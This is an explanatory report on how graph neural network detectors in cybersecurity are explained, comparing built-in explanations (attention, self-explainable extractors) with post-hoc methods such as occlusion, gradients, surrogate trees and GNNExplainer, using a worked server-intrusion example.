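# Built-in and post-hoc explanations of graph neural networks in cybersecurity, and what analysts and the law require of them

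## Graph neural networks in security work and the alerts they produce

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input, meaning a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Much of the data in computer security can be represented this way. A program is a set of statements with jumps between them, an intrusion is a chain of processes, files and network connections, and payment fraud runs through accounts that send each other money. Researchers have trained GNNs on these graphs to detect malware, intrusions, vulnerable code and fraud. The output is usually a score or a label, and when the score is high enough the system raises an alert, which a person must check. Because the score comes without reasons, researchers either design the model so that its own computation shows what it used, or apply a second method to the trained model to explain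 its output.

The older method of malware detection, which compares a file with a list of known patterns, or signatures, struggles with malware that is new or disguised. Models that learn from single attributes or from sequences cope better, but Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Malware Detection*, argue that they miss the relations between the parts of a program's behaviour. Those relations often contain the evidence. For example, it is ordinary for a process to open a network connection, but much less so if a web server has just started that process and the process has just read the password file.

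### Attributed graphs and message passing

Take an invented record of a few seconds on one server. It holds five events, and each event is an edge between two nodes:

- A: the web server starts a shell (a program that carries out typed commands)
- B: the shell reads the password file
- C: the shell connects to an outside address
- D: the login service writes a log
- E: the scheduler writes a temporary file

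The five edges join eight nodes. Each node also has attributes, which are numbers that encode facts about it, such as whether it is a process or a file and which user owns it. An attributed graph is a set of nodes, a set of edges and a table whose row xᵢ holds the attributes of node i.

A GNN turns each row into a representation, a new list of numbers, by a procedure that researchers call message passing. The representation starts as the attributes themselves, hᵢ⁽⁰⁾ = xᵢ. In round l the network then performs two operations for every node, which He, Ji and Huang (2023), in *ILLUMINATI*, write in essence as follows:

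nᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = AGG({hⱼ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ : j is a neighbour of i})

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = UPDATE(hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, nᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

AGG (aggregate) combines the neighbours' representations into one, commonly by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and its result must not depend on the order of the neighbours. UPDATE combines this result with the node's own previous representation, usually through learned weights and a simple nonlinear function. All nodes share the same weights, so one trained model works on graphs of any size and shape (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). After k rounds, a node's representation depends on everything up to k steps away.

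In a toy example, the web server starts with the number 1 and every other node with 0. AGG is a sum, UPDATE adds half of that sum to the node's own number, and the network ignores the direction of the edges. After the first round, the shell has 0.5, because its neighbours held 1, 0 and 0, and the password file still has 0. After the second round, the password file has 0.25, half of what the shell held, so its number now reflects a web server two steps away. If the login service, rather than the shell, had read the file, the file's number would have stayed at 0. The log and the temporary file remain at 0 however many rounds the network runs, because no path joins them to the web server.

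In practice, a representation has many numbers, and training determines the weights. Information still spreads in the same way, which makes explanations difficult because, by the last round, the influence of a single edge has reached several nodes and mixed there with that of other edges.

### How security data become graphs

Someone has to decide what counts as a node and what counts as an edge. Four choices cover most of the work on security.

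| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance graph | Processes, files, network addresses | Timed events, e.g. "reads" or "starts" | Does this activity belong to an intrusion? |
| Control-flow or code graph | Statements or blocks of instructions | Possible order of execution, flow of data | Is this program malicious or vulnerable? |
| Network-flow graph | Machines or their addresses | Connections, with port, duration and volume | Is this connection part of an attack? |
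| Payment graph | Accounts, cards, merchants | Payments, with amount and time | Is this account or payment fraudulent? |

The invented record above is a provenance graph. A parser builds such a graph from an operating system's audit log, turning events into edges as they arrive, so the graph keeps growing.

Code graphs come from source text or from compiled programs. He and colleagues give the example of a "double free", an error in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice and which an attacker can exploit. Their sample program releases the memory on line 9 and again on line 12. Each statement becomes a node, the edges record control flow and data flow, and the attributes record syntax, including keywords such as `free`. A programmer would identify nodes 9 and 12 and that keyword as the cause. Source text is rarely available for malware, so analysts disassemble the file to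 recover its control flow, or run it in an isolated environment and record its system calls. Disguised code can defeat disassembly, and the recording covers only what the program did during that run.

A network flow summarises one connection: which machine contacted which, through which port, for how long and with how many bytes. It usually omits the content of the traffic. Payment graphs have a similar form and can expose a ring of accounts that pass money in a circle, even when each payment is small. Message passing can fail on these graphs when a fraudulent account deals mostly with honest ones, because averaging over its neighbours makes it look honest. Bahi surveys GNNs in twelve fields, including fraud and cybersecurity, and finds that this mismatch between neighbours, called heterophily, and the size of the graphs weaken the same models in almost all of them.

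The choice of graph also limits what any explanation can contain, because an explanation of a GNN can point only to nodes, edges or attributes in the graph. If the flow records omit the content of a message, no explanation will reveal that the message held a stolen password.

### What the detector predicts

A GNN can classify a node, an edge or a whole graph. To classify a node (is this account fraudulent?), the model passes the node's final representation to a small classifier. For an edge (is this connection an attack?), it uses the representations of both ends, often with the edge's own attributes. To classify a whole graph, such as a program, the model must first merge all the node representations into one, for instance by averaging them. This step, called pooling, can combine information from parts of a graph that no path connects. In the server example, pooling is the first step at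 which the log and the web server influence the same number.

Detectors also differ in what they learn from. A supervised detector trains on labelled examples, such as the code graphs described by He and colleagues, from which the model learns to tell "benign" from "vulnerable" code. An anomaly detector trains on normal activity and reports departures from it. KAIROS, a GNN-based intrusion detector for provenance graphs, is an anomaly detector. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) describes how it works. For each new event, the model updates the states of the two nodes involved, then predicts the event's type (read, write, execute and so on) from its context. The prediction error is the anomaly score. KAIROS adds up these scores in 15-minute windows, marks nodes that repeatedly behave oddly, links suspicious windows that share nodes, and raises an alert when the linked sequence crosses a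 threshold. In an April 2018 test attack on a machine called CADETS, from a dataset collected by the US defence research agency DARPA, the sequence consisted of five windows, from 11:00 to about 12:15.

A supervised model raises an alert when a graph resembles past examples labeled as bad, so an explanation can point to that resemblance. An anomaly detector raises an alert when something is improbable, which can include harmless events such as a repair that an administrator makes once a year. An explanation of its alert can therefore show only why the event was improbable.

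### The people who receive the alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that receives, checks and responds to an organisation's security alerts. Organisations may staff their own SOC, hire a provider, or do both. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how alerts reach the SOC. Firewalls, antivirus programs and intrusion detectors send their logs and alerts to a central security information and event management (SIEM) platform. The SIEM converts them to one format, applies rules that correlate events from different sources, and ranks the resulting alarms. An analyst then judges whether an alarm is false or needs escalation. A GNN detector is another source of alerts in this process.

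*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes three tiers of analysts in a security operations centre (SOC). Tier 1 analysts triage alerts by validating them, assessing their severity and escalating some of them. Tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated incidents, correlate events and try to attribute the incidents. Tier 3 analysts proactively hunt for threats, carry out forensic work and refine the detection rules. Detection is of little use if the hand-over between people fails. When attackers installed card-stealing malware at the American retailer Target in 2013, a newly bought tool detected it and a SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, but staff there ignored it, according to Alahmadi and colleagues.

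Most work in a security operations centre (SOC) starts with an alert. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports the results of an annual survey by the training organisation SANS, which 444 practitioners answered. Of these, 86% said that alerts from endpoint security (software on laptops and servers) trigger a response from their SOC, and 63% said that evidence from proactive hunting does. Some form of AI or machine learning was used by 79%, but only 36% had made it a defined part of their operations.

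The number of alerts a SOC receives is harder to establish than the averages in research papers suggest. Rastogi and colleagues give a mean of 3,832 a day, of which analysts ignore 62%. Both numbers match a survey by Vectra AI, a company that sells detection software. Vectra AI's *Research Reveals Growing Distrust for Threat Detection Tools* (2024) reports that 2,000 security professionals could deal with 38% of their alerts, and Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* gives 3,832 as the company's daily count for that year. An earlier Vectra survey, covered in BetaNews' *71 percent of organizations may have been breached and not know it*, found 4,484 alerts a day, 67% of which analysts could not handle. The latest survey, of 1,450 people (Vectra AI, 2026), found 2,992 a day according to Techzine, with 63% unaddressed. Across the three surveys, the reported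 volume fell by a third, but the share left unaddressed changed little.

These figures are recollections collected by a vendor with a commercial interest, and a mean can obscure large differences between organisations. In another vendor's survey, Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, the median organisation receives roughly 100 alerts a day, but the mean is close to 1,000 because a few very large environments raise it.

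In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted alerts instead of asking analysts about them. They obtained 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 from the nine-person SOC of a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The daily number ranged from 24,000 to 134,000, though from 2020 a router dealt with some of them automatically. About 0.01% were connected with a successful attack. At least 27% concerned failed attempts, and 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, where the system correctly matched a security event that had a legitimate business reason, such as an outdated Java version kept for an old application. The data come from one research institution with an unusually open network, and they leave out alerts from individual machines, which are the kind a provenance-based GNN would produce. They still give the best available picture of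 the setting in which an explanation has to work. Most alerts that an analyst opens will turn out not to matter, but few of these will be detector errors.

### Two meanings of "why this alert?"

Suppose a detector watches the server with the five events and raises an alert whenever A is present with B or C. The rule and the events are invented, although Dhanuka and Rastogi illustrate their system with a very similar incident. All five edges are present, so the detector raises an alert, and an analyst asks why.

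An answer that includes D or E is wrong, since the rule uses neither. "Because of A" is incomplete, since a web server that starts a shell which does nothing further sets off no alert. "Because of A and B" and "because of A and C" are both correct, as either pair would have been enough to set off the alert. "Because of A, B and C" includes every edge the rule uses, but it can mislead, because a reader will suppose that the detector needed all three, when it would have raised the alert without B. A list of edges cannot express "at least one", so the most accurate short answer is a sentence: the web server started a shell, and the shell did at least one of two further things.

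The analyst may, however, have meant to ask what happened on the server, which calls for an account of events in order. Somebody probably took control of the web server, opened a shell, read the password file and contacted an outside machine. B and C both matter here, whether or not the detector needed them, because one suggests stolen passwords and the other a channel through which they may have left. Dhanuka and Rastogi make the same distinction. KAIROS already gives the analyst a subgraph of the suspected attack, which shows what took place, and their explanation module adds why the model flagged those events.

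An accurate account of what happened does not show whether the reason for the alert is sound. A second detector might raise an alert whenever E is present, because in its training data the scheduler happened to write temporary files during attacks. On this server it gives the same alert as the first detector, and the account of the intrusion is the same, but it will miss the next attack without a temporary file. Such errors do occur. Shokouhinejad and colleagues report that researchers have often taken their harmless samples from the host operating system, and that models can then separate files merely by whether they belong to that system.

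An analyst may know exactly why an alert fired and still learn little about the incident. In November 2021 an attacker entered a server at the Illinois centre through a misconfigured database, downloaded three files within minutes, and then used the server to probe other machines. Yang and colleagues trace 1,069 alerts to a single kind of login attempt that the server made against outside hosts. Each alert fired because a written rule had matched. That did not explain how the attacker had got in, which the researchers reconstructed from the incident report and the alerts.

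Some alerts are benign triggers, in which the detector correctly applies its rule to harmless activity. If the shell on the example server belonged to an administrator's maintenance script, the analyst could not decide to close the alert from even a perfect explanation of the rule, because that decision requires knowledge of the organisation that the graph does not contain. A tier 1 analyst clearing a queue therefore benefits most from an explanation of the events and their context, while the tier 3 analyst who refines the detection rules needs to know what the model responded to.

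In the invented example, anyone can check an answer against the rule. A trained GNN has only weights, not a readable rule, so an explanation of its decision has to come either from how its designers built it or from a method that probes it from outside.

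## What separates a built-in explanation from one added afterwards

The detector in the server example raises an alert when edge A (the web server starts a shell) occurs together with B (the shell reads the password file) or C (the shell connects to an outside address). Someone who has the rule can follow it as it runs and see that the condition holds because A and B are present. Those steps are the explanation, and the detector cannot reach its result without them. Someone who has only the finished program can take a graph with all three edges, delete one edge at a time, and run the program again. The alert disappears when A is deleted but remains when only B or only C is deleted, because the other still satisfies the rule. Even though this person ran every test correctly, they will report that only A mattered and miss that the alert also required B or C.

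One question separates the two explanations: does the prediction pass through the explanation, or does someone compute the explanation from a model that is already finished? In the first case the explanation is built-in, in the second it is post-hoc. Write G for the graph, ŷ for the prediction and z for the explanation:

Built-in: z = e(G), then ŷ = g(z)

Post-hoc: ŷ = f(G), then z = E(f, G)

In the built-in form, g receives only z, so a change to the graph that leaves z unchanged cannot change the prediction. In the post-hoc form, f is complete before E runs, and removing E would not change any alert. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same distinction and warns that a separate explainer may misrepresent how the model works internally.

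The definition concerns only where the explanation sits in the computation. A detector whose e returns the entire graph meets it, even though the analyst learns nothing from that explanation. A post-hoc statement can still be exactly right, as "without A there would have been no alert" is here.

### Other ways to sort explanations

Researchers also sort explanations by three distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one.

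| Distinction | What it separates | In the server example |
|---|---|---|
| Local or global | One decision, or the model's behaviour in general | "A and B were present", or "it alerts on A with B or C" |
| Model-specific or model-agnostic | Methods tied to one kind of model, or methods that work on any | Reading the rule, or deleting edges and running the program again |
| Factual or counterfactual | A part of the graph that is enough for the decision, or a change that would have reversed it | A with B, or the removal of A |

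Whether an explanation is post-hoc or intrinsic is a separate question from whether it is local or global, and from whether the method works on any model or only some. *GNN Explainers 2.0*, a tutorial by Khan, Ke and colleagues, lists these distinctions side by side. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives post-hoc examples of each kind. SHAP, which divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the input features, is local. A partial dependence plot, which shows how the output varies with a feature across a whole dataset, is global. Saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, work only on neural networks and similar models, while LIME, which also highlights influential features, works on any model. A decision tree is interpretable by design, and it gives both a local explanation, the path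 that one case takes, and a global one, the tree itself. A reader can also get a counterfactual from the tree by finding the nearest branch that ends in the other answer.

The terms "model-specific" and "model-agnostic" can obscure the difference between built-in and post-hoc explanations. A built-in explanation always belongs to one particular model, so "model-specific" can be taken to mean "built-in", although many post-hoc methods are model-specific too. "Model-agnostic" has two senses. Khan and colleagues use it for methods that do not need the model's internals, and their example is GNNExplainer, a post-hoc explainer that searches for a mask over edges and attributes. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) also calls GNNExplainer model-agnostic, but because the explainer works with any GNN architecture. Only the second sense fits GNNExplainer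 well, because it finds its mask by gradient descent, using gradients from inside the model. This difference matters to anyone who wants to explain a detector bought from a vendor, who may not give access to the model's internals.

### Attention weights

In each round of message passing, a graph attention network computes a weight for each edge and combines messages using a weighted sum or average instead of a plain one. Khan and colleagues classify these networks as intrinsically explainable. Koistinen and colleagues use the same idea in an intrusion detector for industrial control systems, so that operators can see which sensors and devices the model connected.

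The prediction depends on both the weights and the representations they multiply, so a large weight on an uninformative message has little effect. Moreover, readers usually see an edge's average weight over all rounds, which the network never computes. Suppose a two-round network classifies the password file. The web server can influence the file only through the shell. Edge A carries the server's message to the shell in round one, and edge B carries the result to the file in round two. If A has weight 0.9 in round one and B has weight 0.25 in round two, A's share in the classification is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. A's weight in round two affects the shell's final representation, which the file's classification does not use. If that weight is also 0.9, averaging gives A a score of 0.9, four times its share.

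Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, correct the scores by multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the paths. They tested the scores on 100 nodes per dataset, suppressing the attention on one edge at a time and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. For a two-layer attention network on Cora, a dataset of scientific papers linked by citations, the correlation with that fall was 0.18 for the averaged weights and 0.85 for the corrected scores. The researchers conclude that attention networks are highly explainable. But for GATv2, a later version of the architecture, the correlations were only 0.01 and 0.10, although the corrected scores were still good at identifying the edges that would change the predicted label.

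*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) recounts a similar dispute among language researchers in 2019. Two groups found that a large attention weight need not mark an important input, and a third replied that attention can be faithful in certain cases. By the definition above, the raw weights are a built-in but partial explanation, and any score computed from them afterwards is post-hoc, including the corrected one.

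Koistinen and colleagues report a separate complaint from the developers of another industrial detector, that learned attention need not match the physical causes in the plant. That may well be true, but it is not evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, because a model can rely on a relation that has no physical basis, and a faithful explanation would then show that relation.

### A self-explainable GNN with an opaque extractor

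In a self-explainable GNN, an extractor e selects a subgraph of the input graph G and a classifier g predicts from that subgraph, which *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) writes as g(e(G)). The explanation is built-in because the prediction is computed from the explanatory subgraph. However, the extractor is usually a neural network that has seen the whole graph, and the subgraph does not show why the extractor chose these edges and left out others.

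In an extreme case, the extractor recognises A and C but passes on only D, the harmless log entry. For a quiet server, it passes on only E, the temporary file. The classifier learns that D means "attack" and E means "normal". The detector is accurate and its prediction does depend on D, but the analyst is told that the login service's log caused the alert. Azzolin and colleagues call this a degenerate explanation and show that training can reward it as fully as a faithful one. In an earlier paper, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues found that what such models extract can also fail to meet accepted definitions of faithfulness.

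The design guarantees that the explanation shows what the classifier received, but not what the model responded to. It is still reasonable to call the explanation built-in, since the detector cannot run without it, but being built-in is a weaker reason to favor an explanation than it sounds.

### A decision tree that imitates a GNN

A surrogate is a simple model trained to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one. *Interpreting GNN-based IDS Detections Using Provenance Graph Structural Features* (2023) uses decision trees based on structural features of the provenance graph as surrogates for GNN intrusion detectors. A tree's explanations of the GNN are post-hoc, because the GNN raised its alert without the tree. If a SOC deployed the tree in place of the GNN, the tree's explanations would be built-in.

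A surrogate tree can match a model's output on every available record without reaching it in the same way, contrary to the claim in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) that a tree which approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" the model performs. Suppose that, in all the available records, the shell never makes an outside connection without also reading the password file. A tree that tests for A and B will then agree with the example detector on every record, although the detector also responds to A and C. They will disagree once an attacker connects outward without reading the file. A model's owner can exploit this difference. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) proves, for a simple setting, that a model can make openly discriminatory decisions that the surrogate tree does not reveal.

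Surrogate models have helped find real faults in security models. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trustee, which takes an existing model and its training data and returns a decision tree and a report on likely weaknesses. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes its use on four network-security models. The top parts of all four trees were identical and pointed to a shortcut based on "time to live", a counter in each packet that limits how many routers it may cross. A second round exposed another shortcut, in a feature that records the initial window size of the return traffic. After a third round the trees showed no obvious problems, but the researchers would not guarantee that the models had none. That caution seems right, because a surrogate can reveal suspected faults to check on the model itself, but a tree without visible faults is only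 weak evidence that the model is sound.

### An attack subgraph without a reason

KAIROS, the anomaly detector for provenance graphs, assembles its subgraph of the suspected attack only after raising the alert, from the suspicious nodes and all the events that connect them. The prediction does not depend on this subgraph, so the subgraph is not a built-in explanation. It is not a post-hoc explanation of the model either, because no step looks for the edges that made the scores high. *ORTHRUS* similarly describes a GNN that detects the attack and a separate dependency analysis that then reconstructs the attack path. *OMNISEC* (2025), which presents a detector built on a large language model, calls its reconstructed graph "the explanation of the attack". This wording is accurate if it is not taken to mean that the graph explains the detector.

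One part of the KAIROS output is a true built-in explanation. KAIROS raises an alert when a sum of scores crosses a threshold, so "these windows together exceeded the limit" correctly explains the last step, and an analyst can check the sum. The output doesn't show why the GNN scored any single event as unusual, so Dhanuka and Rastogi add their explainers to find out.

Conversely, an explanation of the model cannot stand in for an explanation of the incident. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a model that predicts a phenomenon perfectly, together with an explanation that describes the model perfectly, does not establish how the phenomenon works. The model is checked against outcomes and the explanation against the model, so neither check tests the mechanism behind the phenomenon. Oh and Jin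 write about scientific models, but their argument also applies to alerts, including those with built-in explanations. The edges that a detector used are candidate facts about an intrusion, which an investigator has to corroborate with other evidence.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for built-in explanations is in computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. The argument rests on three premises: post-hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful to the model, high-stakes decisions need faithful explanations, and interpretable models can match black boxes in accuracy. If all three hold, there is little reason to explain a black box instead of replacing it.

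**A post-hoc explanation cannot be fully faithful to its model.** Rudin argues that if it matched everything the model computes, it would equal the model, and the original model would be unnecessary. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs may not show how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, beyond its correlations with age and criminal history, in which case ProPublica's model reproduced the scores using different factors.

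The argument works against surrogates, because a surrogate stands in for the whole model, but it doesn't apply to narrower claims. "Without A there would have been no alert" is true of the example detector, even though it doesn't reproduce the whole detector. Rudin answers that such partial explanations leave out too much. She shows saliency maps of one photograph of a dog, and the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image affected the network's output, but not how the network used them. Her answer is fair, but it shows that these explanations are incomplete rather than false, and incompleteness is a matter of degree, so the premise as stated is too strong.

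Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions need faithful explanations, partly because people have to combine a model's output with information the model lacks. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so a judge must account for that separately, and cannot do so properly without knowing what the score already includes. A SOC analyst faces the same problem when an alert has a benign trigger. Knowing that an administrator ran the maintenance script should lower the analyst's suspicion, but by how much depends on whether the detector has already taken the user's role into account.

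Hatherley and colleagues deny that an explanation needs this kind of faithfulness to be useful. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgment, and others rely on them anyway. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which saliency maps raised radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions by 4.7 percentage points compared with the black box alone. Accuracy rose because radiologists who saw the maps more often followed the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong.

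An explanation that improves decisions is hard to call worthless, but the result is about one task, and Hatherley and colleagues also report studies that point the other way, including one in which human-AI teams performed worse with explanations than without them. The objection is also stronger for some jobs than for others. A tier 1 analyst may triage well with an approximate account, but a tier 3 analyst checking whether the detector depends on the scheduler's temporary files needs to know what the model actually used, and an otherwise helpful approximation that omits edge E would not serve that purpose.

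**Interpretable models can match black boxes.** Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On records from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules on age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the models and correct the data improved it much more. Her general explanation is that finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set, and that a large set probably includes a simple model. She presents this as a hypothesis about many domains, and it does not provide a way to find the simple model.

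Rudin's argument is hard to apply to provenance graphs because her evidence comes from tables with a few dozen or a few hundred meaningful columns. A provenance graph is a stream of raw events, and someone has to devise the meaningful features first. Khan and colleagues still list a trade-off between explainability and accuracy as a drawback of intrinsically explainable GNNs. Some evidence from security supports Rudin, however. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) notes that VELOX, a provenance-based detector with a single-layer linear encoder, can rival substantially more complex systems. That weakens the case for complexity, but a linear encoder still turns events into long lists of numbers, which are much harder to interpret than three if-then rules.

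A model's simplicity also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. A decision tree could test for E first and then repeat the same tests for A, B and C under both branches. The path for the server's alert would begin "E is present", although E makes no difference. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations read off trees and rule lists can contain any number of such redundant conditions, and that even these models need a computed explanation that removes them. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites an experiment in two areas of public policy in which interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes.

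Rudin describes a deep network with an added layer that compares parts of a bird photograph with prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and classifies the bird by the weighted similarities. This network is about as accurate as the original network, and Rudin counts its explanations as "the actual computations of the model". But a deep network still computes the features being compared, so the feature extractor remains opaque. Rudin acknowledges a spectrum between fully transparent and lightly constrained models. Most built-in designs for graphs fall somewhere in the middle, so evidence about three-rule lists does not automatically apply to them.

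The third premise holds up only as a burden of proof. Rudin proposes, as the milder of two possible mandates, that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That is a reasonable demand for GNN detectors, and VELOX suggests that a simpler model may sometimes do as well or better.

### Detectors that the user cannot redesign

Rudin's advice is for people who can choose what to build. A SOC often has no such choice, because its detector came from a vendor, an open-source project with trained weights, or a team that has since left. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* argues that post-hoc explainers are the only option for pre-existing, inaccessible and legacy systems. Dhanuka and Rastogi add such an explainer to KAIROS. Their module takes the alert as input and queries the model without changing the detection pipeline,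 so the SOC does not have to retrain the detector or verify again that it catches attacks.

The argument is sound but covers fewer cases than it seems to, because post-hoc explainers also need access to the detector. The module for KAIROS uses the trained network, the relevant part of the provenance graph and the anomaly score of each event, and one of its explainers learns its mask over 200 rounds of gradient descent. An open-source detector provides all of this. Trustee needs the model and its training data, which a vendor may refuse to share. Deleting edges and rerunning the detector requires only permission to submit altered graphs and see the scores, without access to weights or data. Rudin points out that outsiders may not have even that permission when the model is proprietary.

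A buyer in this last position depends on whatever explanation the vendor chooses to display and cannot test it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) finds such explanations of very limited use where the two sides' interests conflict, as they may when a customer asks why an expensive product missed an intrusion. A model may also be opaque only because it is secret. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS indicates that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. For a detector like that, a right to inspect the model is more useful than any explainer, but the buyer would have to negotiate that right before signing the contract.

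## How post-hoc explainers find the nodes and edges behind a decision

A post-hoc explainer takes a trained detector and one of its alerts, and must identify which parts of the graph mattered. For the server with five events, anyone who can run the detector can do this by brute force, because five edges make only 32 subgraphs. Twelve of them set off the alert. Two of the twelve, A with B and A with C, are minimal, meaning that removing any edge stops the alert. The minimal sets of deletions that stop the alert are A alone and B together with C. Either list can be worked out from the other, because a set of deletions stops the alert only if it removes at least one edge from every minimal subgraph.

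A provenance graph with 1,000 edges has about 10³⁰¹ subgraphs, too many to test individually. Explainers avoid this exhaustive search, but each returns only part of what it would show. They also differ in whether they score nodes, edges or attributes, how much access to the detector they need, and how long they take per alert.

### Deletions and gradients

The simplest shortcut is to delete one edge, run the detector again and record how far the score falls. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, call this occlusion and write it as

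Occ(i, j) = Φ(G) − Φ(G without edge (i, j))

where Φ is the model's output. It costs one run per edge and needs no access to the model's internals. On the server only A gets a score above 0, so B and C rank level with the login service's log entry.

Gradient methods use a derivative instead of deleting parts of the graph. They treat each edge as a number, 1 if the edge is present, and compute how fast the score would change if that number changed slightly. Khan and colleagues point out that one forward and one backward pass through the network cover all the edges. The same calculation can score attributes. These methods need access to the model's internals for the backward pass.

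The rule in the example has no gradient, because an edge is either there or not. A smooth version gives the edges A to E weights a to e between 0 and 1, and sets the alert score to

p = a(b + c − bc)

This is the probability of an alert if each edge were present independently, with a probability equal to its weight. It matches the rule when every weight is 0 or 1. If all the weights are 1, the derivative is 1 for A. It is 0 for B and C because of an effect called saturation, in which weakening one of them changes nothing while the other is at full strength.

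So the gradient and the deletion give the same answer, and both miss B and C. He, Rafiey and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree for a linear GNN if each edge gets a separate score in each round of message passing. They also found that the two methods gave very similar results in a nonlinear network with four layers. Agreement between two explainers is therefore weak evidence that their answer is complete.

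Deleting several edges at once would find B and C, but a graph with 1,000 edges has 499,500 pairs to test. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in molecules, where the bonds of a nitro group can contribute much more together than the sum of their separate scores. Its explainer first divides the graph into groups of neighbouring nodes and then deletes each group whole. This takes little compute, but the groups depend only on how many links the nodes have, not on the detector, so the method helps only if the edges with a joint effect happen to fall into one group.

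A score per edge also leaves out the order in which messages travelled. Decomposition methods divide the prediction among paths through the network, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of rounds of message passing. He, Rafiey and colleagues show how to find the highest-scoring path exactly by working back one round at a time. They tested this on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them "infected". The GNN predicted each node's distance from the nearest infected one. Their method recovered 99% of the correct paths, against 91% for an earlier approximation, in about the same time. An investigator would probably find a chain from web server to shell to outside address more useful than separate edges, but this method too requires access to the model's internals.

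### GNNExplainer and the soft mask

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph G_S that leaves as little doubt as possible about the model's prediction Y. Their objective is to maximise the mutual information between the two:

max MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S), with G_S below a chosen size

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the model gives one label a probability of 1 and highest when all labels are equally likely. H(Y) does not depend on the subgraph, so the task is to find the subgraph for which the model's output has the lowest entropy. As written, this objective can select a subgraph that leads the model to a different label from the one being explained. Given only D and E, the example detector's output also has low entropy, but it predicts that there is no attack. Ying and colleagues avoid this in the version they run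 by minimising −log P(y | G_S), where y is the label the model gave to the full graph.

That still leaves exponentially many subgraphs to search. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 instead of either keeping or dropping it, multiplies the edge by that weight, and improves all the weights together by gradient descent. These weights form the soft mask. To justify this step, Ying and colleagues treat the edges as independent random variables and replace the average loss over many random subgraphs with the loss on one averaged subgraph. This replacement is a valid bound only for convex functions, which neural networks are not. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments in which the procedure works well.

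The prediction term alone gives little reason to drop an irrelevant edge, so the usual loss has two penalties:

−log P(y | masked graph) + α · (sum of the weights) + β · (entropy of the weights)

The size penalty, α, grows with every edge kept. The entropy penalty, β, is highest for weights near ½, which pushes them towards 0 or 1. Finally, the method drops the edges with low weights, leaving the explanatory subgraph. The user chooses the cut-off. Ying and colleagues set the size limit to 10 on real data. On artificial graphs, they set it to the known size of the correct answer, which an analyst investigating a new alert does not have.

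GNNExplainer also learns a mask over attributes. Setting an attribute to zero does not always remove its information (on Linux, user ID 0 is the administrator), so the method replaces masked attributes with values drawn from the data.

In the smooth version of the example, suppose the size penalty is 0.6 per edge, there is no entropy penalty, and the random starting weights are 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The prediction term pushes each weight up with a force equal to the derivative of log p:

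- A: 1/a = 2
- B: (1 − c)/(b + c − bc) = 0.79
- C: (1 − b)/(b + c − bc) = 0.53
- D and E: 0

Only the forces on A and B exceed the penalty of 0.6, so their weights rise while the others fall. As B's weight rises, the force on C shrinks further, and the mask settles on A and B. If B's weight starts at 0.4 and C's at 0.6, the same procedure returns A and C. Both answers are sufficient and correct, but the starting weights determine which one the analyst sees.

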